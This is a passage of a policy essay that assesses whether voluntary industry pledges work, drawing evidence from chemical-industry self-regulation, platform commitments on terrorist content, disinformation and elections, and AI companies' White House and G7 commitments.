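*Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* (Toffel, 2006) reached a similar conclusion using data from thousands of manufacturing facilities. The standard attracted companies that were already cleaner than average, and they improved further after adopting it. Toffel contrasted this with the poor results of programmes without independent verification. However, Vidovic and colleagues note that a team led by Andrew King found no link between certification and lower emissions.

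Responsible Care modelled its audits on those of ISO 14001, yet only the ISO 14001 audits appear to work. The difference may lie in who gets audited. A facility that seeks ISO 14001 certification has often already decided to improve, perhaps because a customer insists on it, and researchers can only partly adjust for that. Responsible Care required audits of every member, including the reluctant ones, so it is a better test of what audits do by themselves, though it can't show what would happen if auditors measured emissions and published the results.

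Certification of products such as coffee and timber also has a mixed record. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of "Sustainable" Certification* found 37 relevant studies, only 14 of which used methods likely to give credible results. Six of those 14 found environmental or economic benefits.

### Would expelling laggards help?

The evidence on expulsion is weaker still. Responsible Care always had the power to expel members, but critics doubted the threat because the association never expelled anyone. Vidovic and colleagues do not report that the new audits led to any expulsions, so their study tests inspection much more than punishment.

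*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) draws on a 2003 comparison of four trade associations' programmes by Lenox and Jennifer Nash, which suggested that a credible threat of expulsion discourages dirtier companies from joining. Customers can then trust the label, but the threat changes who belongs to the programme and not necessarily what any company does. If the dirtiest companies simply stay outside, members' average record improves while total pollution remains the same.

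The usual example of self-regulation with real enforcement is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful. But the institute had few members, they faced little economic competition, and the regulator could shut down their plants.

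Nobody can run a controlled comparison on the institute, because nearly the whole industry joined at once. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give this as a reason for studying the chemical industry instead.

### From pollution to rarer harms

The AI commitments mainly concern severe events that may never happen, so industrial accidents are a closer parallel than daily factory pollution. Responsible Care did surprisingly well at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year (a 69.3% reduction) using instrumental variables, and 0.66 using matching.

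Both estimates show a benefit from the programme, but one is four and a half times the other. They come from the same economists, who found that the programme did not reduce pollution. A company has stronger reasons of its own to prevent explosions than to cut pollution, because an explosion can destroy its plant, kill its staff and bring lawsuits. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the cost of accidents in the American chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Advice on avoiding accidents is useful to members even if nobody checks whether they follow it.

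If this explanation is right, voluntary AI commitments should work better on risks that mainly threaten the company itself, such as the theft of its models, than on harms that fall mostly on other people.

The rarity of accidents also makes a programme's effect much harder to detect. The first accident estimate implies that, without the programme, plants would have had about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a programme that halves this rate, a researcher would need roughly 1,100 plant-years of data from members and as many from non-members. The chemical industry produces that much data in a year or two. Twenty AI companies with the same accident rate would need 55 years to produce the members' share, and the researcher would also need 20 comparable companies that had not signed up to any programme.

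Frontier AI also has nothing like the toxic emissions reports, which covered both members and non-members and began before Responsible Care did. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. They also worried that members might report emissions more carefully than non-members and so look dirtier than they were. This problem would be worse in AI, where a company that searches hard for dangerous behaviour in its models will record more of it than one that barely looks.

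The sizes of the effects on pollution are therefore weak evidence of how much an AI pledge might reduce the risk of a disaster. The findings about membership and incentives probably apply better to AI, because they concern how companies respond to a promise that takes little effort to make and that outsiders can't easily check.

Because there are few accidents to study, researchers could instead track precautions, such as how long outside testers have with a model before release or how many employees can copy its weights. They would need to start recording these before a pledge takes effect and include companies that don't sign. They would also need some evidence that the precautions reduce risk. Responsible Care's auditors spent years confirming that companies had the right management systems, with no detectable effect on emissions.

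## Did platform companies keep the pledges they made on extremism, disinformation and elections?

Social media companies resemble AI developers more than chemical manufacturers do, and some, such as Google, Meta and Microsoft, are AI developers. Three of their pledges are documented in detail. After a terrorist attack in 2019, they agreed to coordinate their response to footage of future attacks. In the European Union, they agreed to report on how they fight disinformation, and before the 2024 elections they promised to take precautions against deceptive AI. Researchers had no data comparable to the toxic emissions reports and few similar companies outside the pledges to use for comparison, so most of their findings are about whether companies kept the pledges, not whether the pledges changed what companies did.

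### The Christchurch Call and a shared database

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Facebook removed 1.5 million videos of it in the next 24 hours, according to *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), a report by the British communications regulator Ofcom. Two months later New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, whose supporters agreed to 25 commitments. *Online Violent Content After Five Years of the Christchurch Call*, from the American think tank AEI, describes these as ranging from laws for governments to technical measures for platforms. In one of the more specific commitments, governments and companies agreed to respond quickly and together to another attack of this kind.

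The companies already had a body that could do this, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017, and it became an independent organisation in 2019. Its members share a database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images and videos. When one company adds the hash of a terrorist video, the others can find copies on their own services without receiving the video itself.

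After Christchurch, GIFCT's members added a crisis procedure. GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol* sets four conditions for using it: a real attack has taken place, the attacker or an accomplice has filmed it, the footage shows murder or attempted murder, and the footage is spreading on members' platforms or soon will be. GIFCT then alerts its members, who pool their hashes. Each company still decides under its own rules what to do when it finds a match.

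The hardest early test came on 14 May 2022, when a gunman inspired by the Christchurch attack killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Twitch cut off his livestream within two minutes of the first shots, and no more than 28 people watched any of it live. GIFCT activated the procedure about two hours after the attack. Over the next day its members added hashes for about 870 visually distinct items, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022), but millions of people still saw the footage.

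Much of the Buffalo attack video's spread was through links. Facebook told Ofcom that its users had mainly shared links to copies on other companies' sites, and Tech Policy Press' *Internet Trolls Should Not Dictate the Terms of Public Exposure to Hate* reported that Facebook users shared one such link more than 12,000 times before the company removed it. GIFCT had announced in 2021 that it would add hashes of links and of attackers' manifestos to its database, but it acknowledged after the attack that neither had been ready in time. Many of the smaller sites hosting the video didn't belong to GIFCT and couldn't use the database. Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed initiative that alerts platforms whether or not they are members, found 105 copies of the video and manifesto on 26 platforms within five days.

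Paul Ash, who coordinated the Call for New Zealand, told RNZ (2022) that the new tools had stopped the Buffalo footage from going "viral". The Counter Extremism Project, an American campaign group, disagreed. Its *GIFCT's Effectiveness In Curbing Extremist Content Online In Question* reported that the video had more than three million views and quoted the group's adviser, the computer scientist Hany Farid, as saying GIFCT should explain why it had failed. Neither side could say how many people would have watched without the database.

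Ofcom's own findings are mixed. It concluded that schemes like the Call and GIFCT had a "notable impact" on the spread of such footage after Christchurch. But it also compared the Buffalo shooting with one in Memphis four months later, which the gunman partly broadcast on Facebook. GIFCT activated the same procedure both times, yet the Buffalo footage spread much further. Ofcom inferred that the industry's response had played very little role in the difference, which it attributed to a small, dedicated group of ideological supporters.

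That inference goes too far, because companies used the procedure in both cases. The comparison shows that other factors matter a great deal, but not what the procedure added. Without it, the Buffalo footage might have spread further. Better evidence would be the number of uploads each company blocked using a hash from another company.

The case that the companies changed how they work is stronger. They had no joint crisis procedure before the Christchurch attack, and they have used one ever since. It is less clear how much of this to credit to the Call, because the attack had already brought the companies heavy criticism. Facebook tightened its rules on live video in May 2019, the month the Call began, and could have been responding to the Call or the criticism.

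### Who controls the database?

A shared database also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly labels a news report or a piece of satire as terrorist material, others may remove it too. Ofcom raised this risk and noted that the consultancy BSR had criticised GIFCT's governance. GIFCT's board then consisted of the four founding companies, and BSR recommended that it consider sharing decisions with outsiders within two years.

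GIFCT has answered some of these concerns. It publishes transparency reports, and New Public's *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* credits it with releasing its hashing algorithm and disclosing more about joint efforts than many of its members had. GIFCT told Ofcom that any company that met its criteria could join. The criteria include publishing regular transparency reports and committing to respect human rights. They protect against abuse, but they probably exclude some of the small file-hosting sites where footage survives longest. GIFCT had 19 members in September 2022.

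Companies have kept the procedure running. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists nine activations of the original version, from an attack in Halle, Germany, in October 2019 to one in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025. GIFCT replaced that version in September 2025 and had activated its closest equivalent eight times by early October 2026. These figures don't show that the procedure is working better, because the criteria changed and the number of attacks varies.

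### The EU's first disinformation code

Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and advertising associations signed the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in October 2018. Microsoft and TikTok joined later. The platforms and advertisers had drafted the code's 15 commitments themselves, at the European Commission's invitation, and each signatory chose which ones applied to it.

For the European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020), Commission staff reviewed the code's first year using the companies' reports, a consultants' study and monitoring by national media regulators. They credited the companies with some real changes. Before the 2019 European elections, the main platforms began labelling political advertisements in the EU and putting them in searchable public libraries. The libraries showed, for example, that Facebook had carried about 444,000 political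 advertisements in the EU between March and September 2019, for around €31.5 million. The regulators noted that many of the products in the companies' reports had been developed for the United States, so the code may have done more to bring existing tools to Europe than to create new ones.

Other figures in the companies' reports were large but hard to interpret. Google reported 314,288 actions against European advertising accounts for misrepresentation, a category that also covers ordinary misleading advertising. Facebook disabled 2.19 billion fake accounts in three months, but that was a worldwide total. Commission staff concluded that, among other companies' websites, the platforms had acted against the "low-hanging fruit", meaning sites that pretend to be something they are not. The staff found it unclear whether the platforms had also cut off advertising money to sites that openly and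 persistently publish falsehoods.

### More detailed promises, incomplete reports

The signatories agreed to a much more demanding version in 2022, with 44 commitments divided into 128 measures. The largest platforms had to report every six months on a standard form, with figures for each country. *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) grades the first reports, which ran to 859 pages.

| Company | Measures missing some written information | Measures missing some figures | Average grade (1 = poor, 3 = good) |
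|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 44% | 53% | 2.1 |
| Meta | 52% | 65% | 2.0 |
| TikTok | 43% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | 54% | 59% | 1.9 |
| Twitter | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

Some answers did not address the question. When asked how it helped users think critically about what they read, Instagram described a campaign about privacy settings and screen time. Other answers were implausible. TikTok reported that fake accounts equalled 0.0067% of its monthly users, while Meta estimated about 5% for its own platforms. The most useful part of the code for judging its effect would have been indicators showing whether disinformation was falling, which the signatories had promised to develop within nine months of signing. They missed that deadline, and Mündges and Park still counted the promise as unfulfilled in 2024.

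Twitter's report was mostly blank or copied from its website. The company, which Elon Musk had bought in October 2022, left the code in May 2023 and later became X. The code had no penalty for leaving, but the Commission opened proceedings against X later that year under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create.

In *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, Botan and Meyer (2025) rated Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok on eight commitments for the first half of 2024, checking the companies' reports against outside evidence where they could. Of the 32 ratings, 4 were high, 16 partial and 12 low. Microsoft was rated low on all eight commitments, though Botan and Meyer caution that its services carry different risks.

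A survey of 91 fact-checkers, researchers and media literacy experts found opinions that often differed from the ratings. TikTok had a high rating for giving researchers access to data, but the experts called its support for researchers poor. Meta's reports on its work with researchers earned only partial and low ratings, but the experts called its support excellent. The survey questions were broader than the ratings, so the two needn't match exactly. Still, a company's reports seem to be a poor guide to how useful its support is.

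### Where the advertising money went

One promise was to stop advertising money from reaching websites that spread disinformation, and outsiders could check this without relying on the companies' reports. Websites publish files naming the advertising networks that sell their space, and the networks publish files naming the sites they accept. *Before & After* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2024) counted a business relationship only when both files confirmed it. It compared the same 461 misinformation sites in December 2021, before the new code, and in January 2024.

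Google had stopped working with 51% of its misinformation sites, including 96% of those in the bottom fifth by traffic but almost none of the most popular. Six of the nine largest networks had dropped 5.4% or fewer of their sites. Papadogiannakis and colleagues visited misinformation sites with an automated browser and found advertisements on 392 of them. Google had delivered at least some of the advertisements on 69% of those sites.

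Counting sites therefore makes the change look much larger than counting readers would. The researchers grouped sites by their traffic in January 2024, so some may have been in the bottom group because losing their advertising had reduced their traffic. They had no comparison group of ordinary news sites and did not try to show whether the code caused the changes. The networks might have dropped the small sites even without the code, since those sites earned them little.

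### Fewer promises once the law applied

In October 2024 the signatories asked the EU to recognise the code under the Digital Services Act, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*. The European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) announced its agreement on 13 February 2025. Joining remained voluntary, as it is with the EU's code for general-purpose AI. But in July 2025 the disinformation code became a benchmark for judging whether platforms obeyed the law, and independent auditors would check each year whether companies had kept the commitments they chose. X stayed out, according to Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part*.

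Before that happened, the companies reduced what they had promised. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compared the measures that 11 of their services accepted in 2022 and in January 2025, and found that the average number fell by 31%. The organisation is a signatory and wants a strong code, but its counts come from the companies' own documents.

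| Subject | Average measures accepted, 2022 | Average measures accepted, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 6.6 | 2.4 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 9.5 | 4.3 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 7.5 | 3.5 | −52% |
| Advertising on disinformation | 6.6 | 4.1 | −38% |
| Tools for users | 10.0 | 6.7 | −33% |
| Fake accounts and manipulation | 4.3 | 3.8 | −11% |

Google withdrew its search engine and YouTube from all the fact-checking measures. It said the measures were neither "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" and that it had other tools to help users judge accuracy. Google, Microsoft and TikTok said they dropped the measures on political advertising because they did not allow political ads. Microsoft's LinkedIn said fact-checking measures were out of proportion to its risks and that terms such as "media literacy" were too vague to audit.

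Some of these reasons are better than others. A company that bans political advertising has less need for rules on labelling it, although outsiders would still want to know whether the ban works. LinkedIn's explanation is harder to accept, because in its 2024 risk assessment it rated election misinformation as a high risk and listed work with outside fact-checkers among its precautions. Botan and Meyer rated Google's reports for the first half of 2024 highly on cooperation with fact-checkers and use of their work, but by January 2025 Google had given up both commitments.

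Legal backing has not yet solved the reporting problem. The companies filed reports under the code for the second half of 2025, according to the European Commission. But *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found problems with completeness, consistency and timeliness in the separate reporting required by the Digital Services Act, at all eight of the largest social media platforms. Some had submitted conflicting information through different channels, so regulators still have to check the figures companies are legally required to report.

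### The Munich election accord

The third pledge required much less. On 16 February 2024, 20 companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on international security. The number of signatories later grew to 27, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) reported that they agreed to adopt "reasonable precautions" against AI-generated material that deceives voters. Their eight commitments included assessing their models for election risks, detecting and responding to deceptive content, and telling the public what they were doing. The accord set no measures of progress and gave outsiders no way to audit the companies.

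Three months later, CyberScoop reported that policymakers and researchers had not seen enough concrete action. The most thorough check, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), came a year after the signing. The center, a law and policy institute at New York University, collected signatories' replies to a May 2024 letter from US senator Mark Warner, their updates for the accord's website that September, and their replies to its own request in December.

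In response to the senator's letter, 85% of companies gave at least some information. Fewer than half sent an update to the website, and 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Only six companies responded all three times: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Across the three occasions, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments. Companies may have taken more trouble over the senator's letter because he can hold hearings and propose laws, but he also wrote first.

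The analysts accepted what companies wrote without checking it, and used each company's best rating from the three occasions. Both choices favoured the companies. But the ratings partly measured how much a company had written, so one that did good work without writing about it would have scored badly. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), which explains the method, attributes 65.5% of the "not met" ratings to companies that had filed no report. Google's work on public education received a partial rating for its website update, which described it in one general sentence, and full marks for its letter to the senator, which listed specific programmes and €25 million in funding.

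The replies to the Brennan Center varied widely. Schrantz (2025), writing for Amazon, described security testing and invisible watermarks on images and video from its new models, but did not mention elections. ElevenLabs, which makes voice-generation software, pointed to an update it had already published on its election preparations. LG AI Research described a new method for detecting AI-generated images and free AI courses for more than 42,000 people a year.

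Google reported the clearest product changes. It had restricted the election questions that its Gemini chatbot would answer and required advertisers to disclose digitally altered material in election advertisements. But Google had announced the advertising rule in 2023, months before the accord, so at least some of the progress companies reported was work they had already decided to do.

The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the result of a major election in 2024. This is weak evidence that the accord worked, since the same thing could have happened if deceptive AI content was not very persuasive. The Munich Security Conference held a discussion among signatories in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024 and a round table in February 2025, according to its page on *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024).

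### Did shared tools last longer than general promises?

GIFCT's database and crisis procedure were still in use in late 2026, after the companies had cut back their disinformation commitments. Tools have some advantages over promises to make an effort. Staff use them every week, other companies notice if someone stops contributing, and each member saves work when another finds a video first. These advantages may help tools last longer, but this one comparison is not enough to show that they do.

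But the disinformation code also included promises to build shared tools, among them a common repository of fact-checks and an independent body to vet researchers who wanted access to sensitive data. By January 2025 Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok had withdrawn from both commitments. The subject of a promise therefore seems to matter at least as much as its form. Almost nobody defends showing videos of murders, and advertisers don't want to appear beside them. Fact-checking, by contrast, offends some politicians and users, and researchers with access to data may find things that embarrass the company. Companies have their own reasons to remove fake accounts, and the measures against those survived almost intact.

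American politics had also changed. On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. The company kept most of its fact-checking commitments in Europe, but warned that it might reconsider them, citing that announcement.

Politics doesn't explain the whole retreat, however. Microsoft's three services cut their measures by more than half, whereas Facebook and Instagram, whose owner had shifted its politics most publicly, cut theirs by about 15%. The approaching annual audits explain Microsoft's cuts better, especially given LinkedIn's complaint about vague terms. The effects of the two pressures are hard to separate because they arrived within weeks of each other and the companies had reason to present their decisions as technical. X left in 2023, before either pressure arrived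 and after a change of owner.

X left a code that required detailed reports twice a year, and nine months later it signed the Munich accord, which required none. When Senator Warner asked for details, X replied that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not describe how they would detect it.

TikTok instead promised in January 2025 to keep paying fact-checkers and giving them information, but only if other signatories with similar services did the same. Conditional pledges can help rivals cooperate, as in the earlier two-company game, but this one also lets TikTok stop without breaking its pledge if Meta ends fact-checking in Europe.

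## Did AI companies keep the promises they made to the White House and the G7?

In 2023, seven months before the Munich accord, several of the same companies made broader promises about AI to the White House. Later that year the G7, a group of seven large democracies, published a code of conduct for AI developers. Neither came with inspections or penalties. Outside researchers have scored all the companies that signed the White House commitments, based on what those companies published. Under the G7 code, companies report on their own practices and nobody checks the reports.

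### What the companies promised the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) lists eight commitments. The two on safety are to red-team new models (attack them to find dangerous behaviour) with help from outside experts, and to share what companies learn about risks with each other and with governments. The two on security are to protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and insiders, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four, on public trust, are to mark AI-generated audio and images, report what models can and can't do, study risks such as bias and loss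 of privacy, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of the promises are specific enough to check. Red-teaming was supposed to cover whether a model could copy itself, find software flaws or help someone make a biological weapon. Others would be hard to break. For example, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams".

The scope of the promises changed between the first two rounds. In July, promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market, including GPT-4. Read literally, this let a company that trailed its rivals keep releasing models that the promises didn't cover. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best. That suited the second group better, since few of them were competing to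 build the most powerful model. But under new qualifiers, companies would share information only in ways consistent with their contracts, and red-team for each listed danger only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

The promises were to last until regulations covered much the same issues. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls them a "bridge to government action". Donald Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but as Wang and colleagues point out, nobody cancelled the companies' commitments.

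### How the signatories scored

Wang and colleagues used 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on the wording of a commitment. They accepted only documents that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, which ruled out leaks and press reports. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which is a little generous. About half the final answers were yes, so two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for this, is about 0.5, which many researchers would call moderate on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

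The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The initial scorers disagreed about seven answers per company on average, so small gaps, such as OpenAI's one-answer lead over Anthropic, mean little.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies with 100% | Companies with 0% |
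|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| Sharing information | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0 | 5 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 3 | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | 0 or 1 | 11 or 10 |

### Points for things companies don't make

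The 92% for marking AI-generated content includes automatic passes for the eight companies whose models don't produce audio or images. The other eight averaged about 84%, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment. Counting the automatic passes as fails would lower the average for all sixteen companies to 42%. None of these figures is simply wrong, but a reader who sees only the 92% will think that twice as many companies acted as actually did.

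Automatic passes also explain why the last row of the table has two values. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% for the security of model weights in their abstract and 22.9% in their results section. On the detailed score sheet, Palantir, which makes data analysis software, gets all three security points because it does not develop frontier models. The average is 22.9% with those points and 16.7% without them. Seven of Palantir's 14 total points on that sheet are for promises that didn't apply to it.

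The scoring was sometimes too harsh as well. Companies promised either to set up rewards for people who find flaws in their AI systems or to include those systems in an existing "bug bounty" programme. Wang and colleagues treated the two options as separate indicators, so a company that did only one, as it had promised, scored 50%. Five companies did one and three did both, so half the signatories kept this promise, even though the average score across all signatories was 34%.

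The eight companies that scored zero on bounties have little excuse, though. A bounty can't attract reports if nobody knows about it, so the missing bounties are much stronger evidence of a broken promise than the missing security documents.

### What a score leaves out

A company could score zero on a commitment even if it had done real work on it. Salesforce, for example, said it had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises, but got no credit because it didn't show that the exercises covered the risks in the commitment. The companies had mostly not promised to publish what they did, except in the commitment on public reporting.

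A company can also get credit for a commitment it has met only weakly. In July 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told the newsletter Transformer (*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*) that most of the first signatories were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. The bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, but Wang and colleagues still gave all three companies at least one point for bounties. Even people who follow this closely can disagree about what a company's published policy covers. Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models, whereas Wang and colleagues credited OpenAI with having expanded it to include them.

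The two assessments agree more closely on testing. Stein-Perlman said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to run the tests the pledge asked for on whether their models could copy themselves. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying. Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered all the listed risks.

According to Wang and colleagues, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories about their pledges for the first anniversary, and all but Inflection replied. Heikkilä found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, and less on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who report problems, and public reporting.

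Wang and colleagues say their results largely agree with this, but there are two differences. The same seven companies averaged 75% on their scale for public reporting, which Heikkilä thought needed more work. They averaged only 38% for the security of model weights, whereas FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* lists cybersecurity and insider threats among the areas where Heikkilä found some progress. The methods probably explain both differences. A researcher who checks whether a report exists may pass one that a journalist finds thin, and a company can describe its security to a journalist in general terms without publishing anything that would satisfy a researcher.

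### The Frontier Model Forum

In the second commitment, the companies agreed to "establish or join a forum" for safety standards and information about risks. Five days after the first signing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Anthropic (2023)). Four rivals are unlikely to have conceived and agreed on a joint organisation in five days, so they were presumably planning it while they negotiated with the White House. Officials may have prompted the plan, or they may have written into the pledge something the companies were about to do anyway.

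Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the Forum had $3 million in revenue in its 2025 financial year, which is very little for a body with six of the world's richest AI developers on its board. It publishes recommended practices, including reports on writing and applying the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. It also supports a $12 million research fund, funded by its founders and philanthropists. One grant helped to produce a 322-question test of whether a model can give practical help with virus experiments, and any company's safety team can use the test.

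Members of the Frontier Model Forum took until March 2025, 20 months after the pledge, to sign an agreement to share confidential information about weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had used the agreement to share security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, among other things, and that this had supported their safety work. It gave no count of what they had shared and no example of a model that a company changed as a result.

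Even so, this is one of the better candidates for a real change in procedure. The companies had promised to work towards this kind of exchange, and they now have a legal agreement and a secure channel for it. The White House probably deserves only part of the credit, because each company gains from hearing about an attack before someone tries it on its models. As in the Stag Hunt, the companies mainly needed assurance that the others would contribute and that sharing wouldn't expose them to legal action under competition law.

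The six Forum members also scored much higher in Wang and colleagues' assessment, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. This doesn't show that joining made them safer, because the Forum admits only companies with a track record of safety. Companies show that record partly through documentation, which is what the researchers scored. Membership also directly earned companies points on two of the three indicators about sharing information with other companies. Without those two indicators, the gap shrinks from 34 percentage points to about 30.

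The gap between early and late signatories (69% against 45%) mostly repeats the gap between Forum members and other companies. Every Forum member signed in the first round, and the only other first-round company was Inflection, which scored 37%. The same six companies signed early, belonged to the Forum and had large safety staffs, so we can't tell from these figures which of the three accounts for the gap.

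All 16 signatories met the promise to join a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Far fewer shared anything with the government that they hadn't already made public. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the institute examine their models for risks. Meta said it had kept the promise to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limits. Wang and colleagues disagreed, but nothing in the pledge settles whether publishing counts as sharing.

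### Would the companies have done it anyway?

Some of the promised work had started before July 2023. That month, the law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) described red-teaming as something many AI companies already did. Six of the eight companies that made audio or image models were on the steering committee of an industry coalition, formed in 2021, for labelling the origin of digital content. Every signatory reported what its models could do, but companies also do this to advertise.

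Wang and colleagues couldn't separate this from the effect of the pledges, and don't claim to. They scored only companies that had signed, on one date, with no earlier baseline. That gives them one of the four numbers needed in the earlier example of ten signatories and ten non-signatories. Someone could get a second by using archived web pages to score the same companies as of June 2023. Finding comparable non-signatories would be harder. xAI doesn't appear to have signed, but it was only just starting up when the first companies did.

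Still, the pledges may have affected what companies said about their work. Google published an update on its progress in 2023, and Salesforce published one in 2024. Anthropic set up a web page that lists each of its voluntary commitments and what it has done to meet them. The companies probably wouldn't have written these documents if they hadn't made the promises. The added disclosure helps outsiders, but the pledges didn't necessarily change testing or security.

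Trump's election in November 2024 offered a partial test, because the officials who had obtained the promises were about to leave. FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would stick to them. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent statements that didn't answer directly, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The two companies that committed most clearly had each scored 40% or less, while the highest scorers gave no direct answer. The leading companies may have been reluctant to praise Biden's programme in front of the next president. Whatever their reasons, the companies' answers don't reliably show what they did in practice.

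The scoring stopped three weeks before Trump took office, so it covers only a period when the White House wanted companies to keep the promises. If political pressure made companies disclose their work, the same 30 questions should produce lower scores for 2025 and 2026. Some companies might score higher for other reasons, such as new laws or the dangers of newer models.

### Reporting to the G7

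The G7's code of conduct came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started when it chaired the group in 2023. The code lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, in areas such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. Companies didn't sign it the way they had signed the White House pledges. The G7 asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, to find a way to monitor who was following it. In February 2025, the OECD launched a questionnaire for this purpose, which any organisation can answer (OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*).

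Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names 13 companies that committed to taking part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first round was due to close on 15 April 2025. The OECD had published reports from 12 of the companies by 23 April and published Amazon's on 31 October. That is very good follow-through for a voluntary commitment. It helped that the promise had a deadline, that anyone could see who had missed it, and that keeping it took some staff time but no product changes.

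By the end of November 2026 the OECD had listed 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years. Cohere was the only White House signatory to report for the first time in 2026. Many of the other first-time reporters were small firms or users of AI, such as RATP, the Paris public transport operator. Amazon had not filed a second report, and Meta, Apple, Nvidia, IBM and xAI had filed none.

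The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analyses the first 20 reports. Large technology companies described more advanced methods of evaluating risks and paid more attention to dangers for society as a whole. Developers of the most capable models said they had set capability thresholds that would trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few used technical tools such as watermarks. This low use of technical tools is hard to reconcile with the 92% in the White House scoring, but less so when the automatic passes are excluded.

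The OECD (2025) announced in a press release that leading developers were "taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". The companies' reports can't support that claim, because the OECD says on its website that it does not review or verify what organisations submit. It could say only that companies had reported taking such steps.

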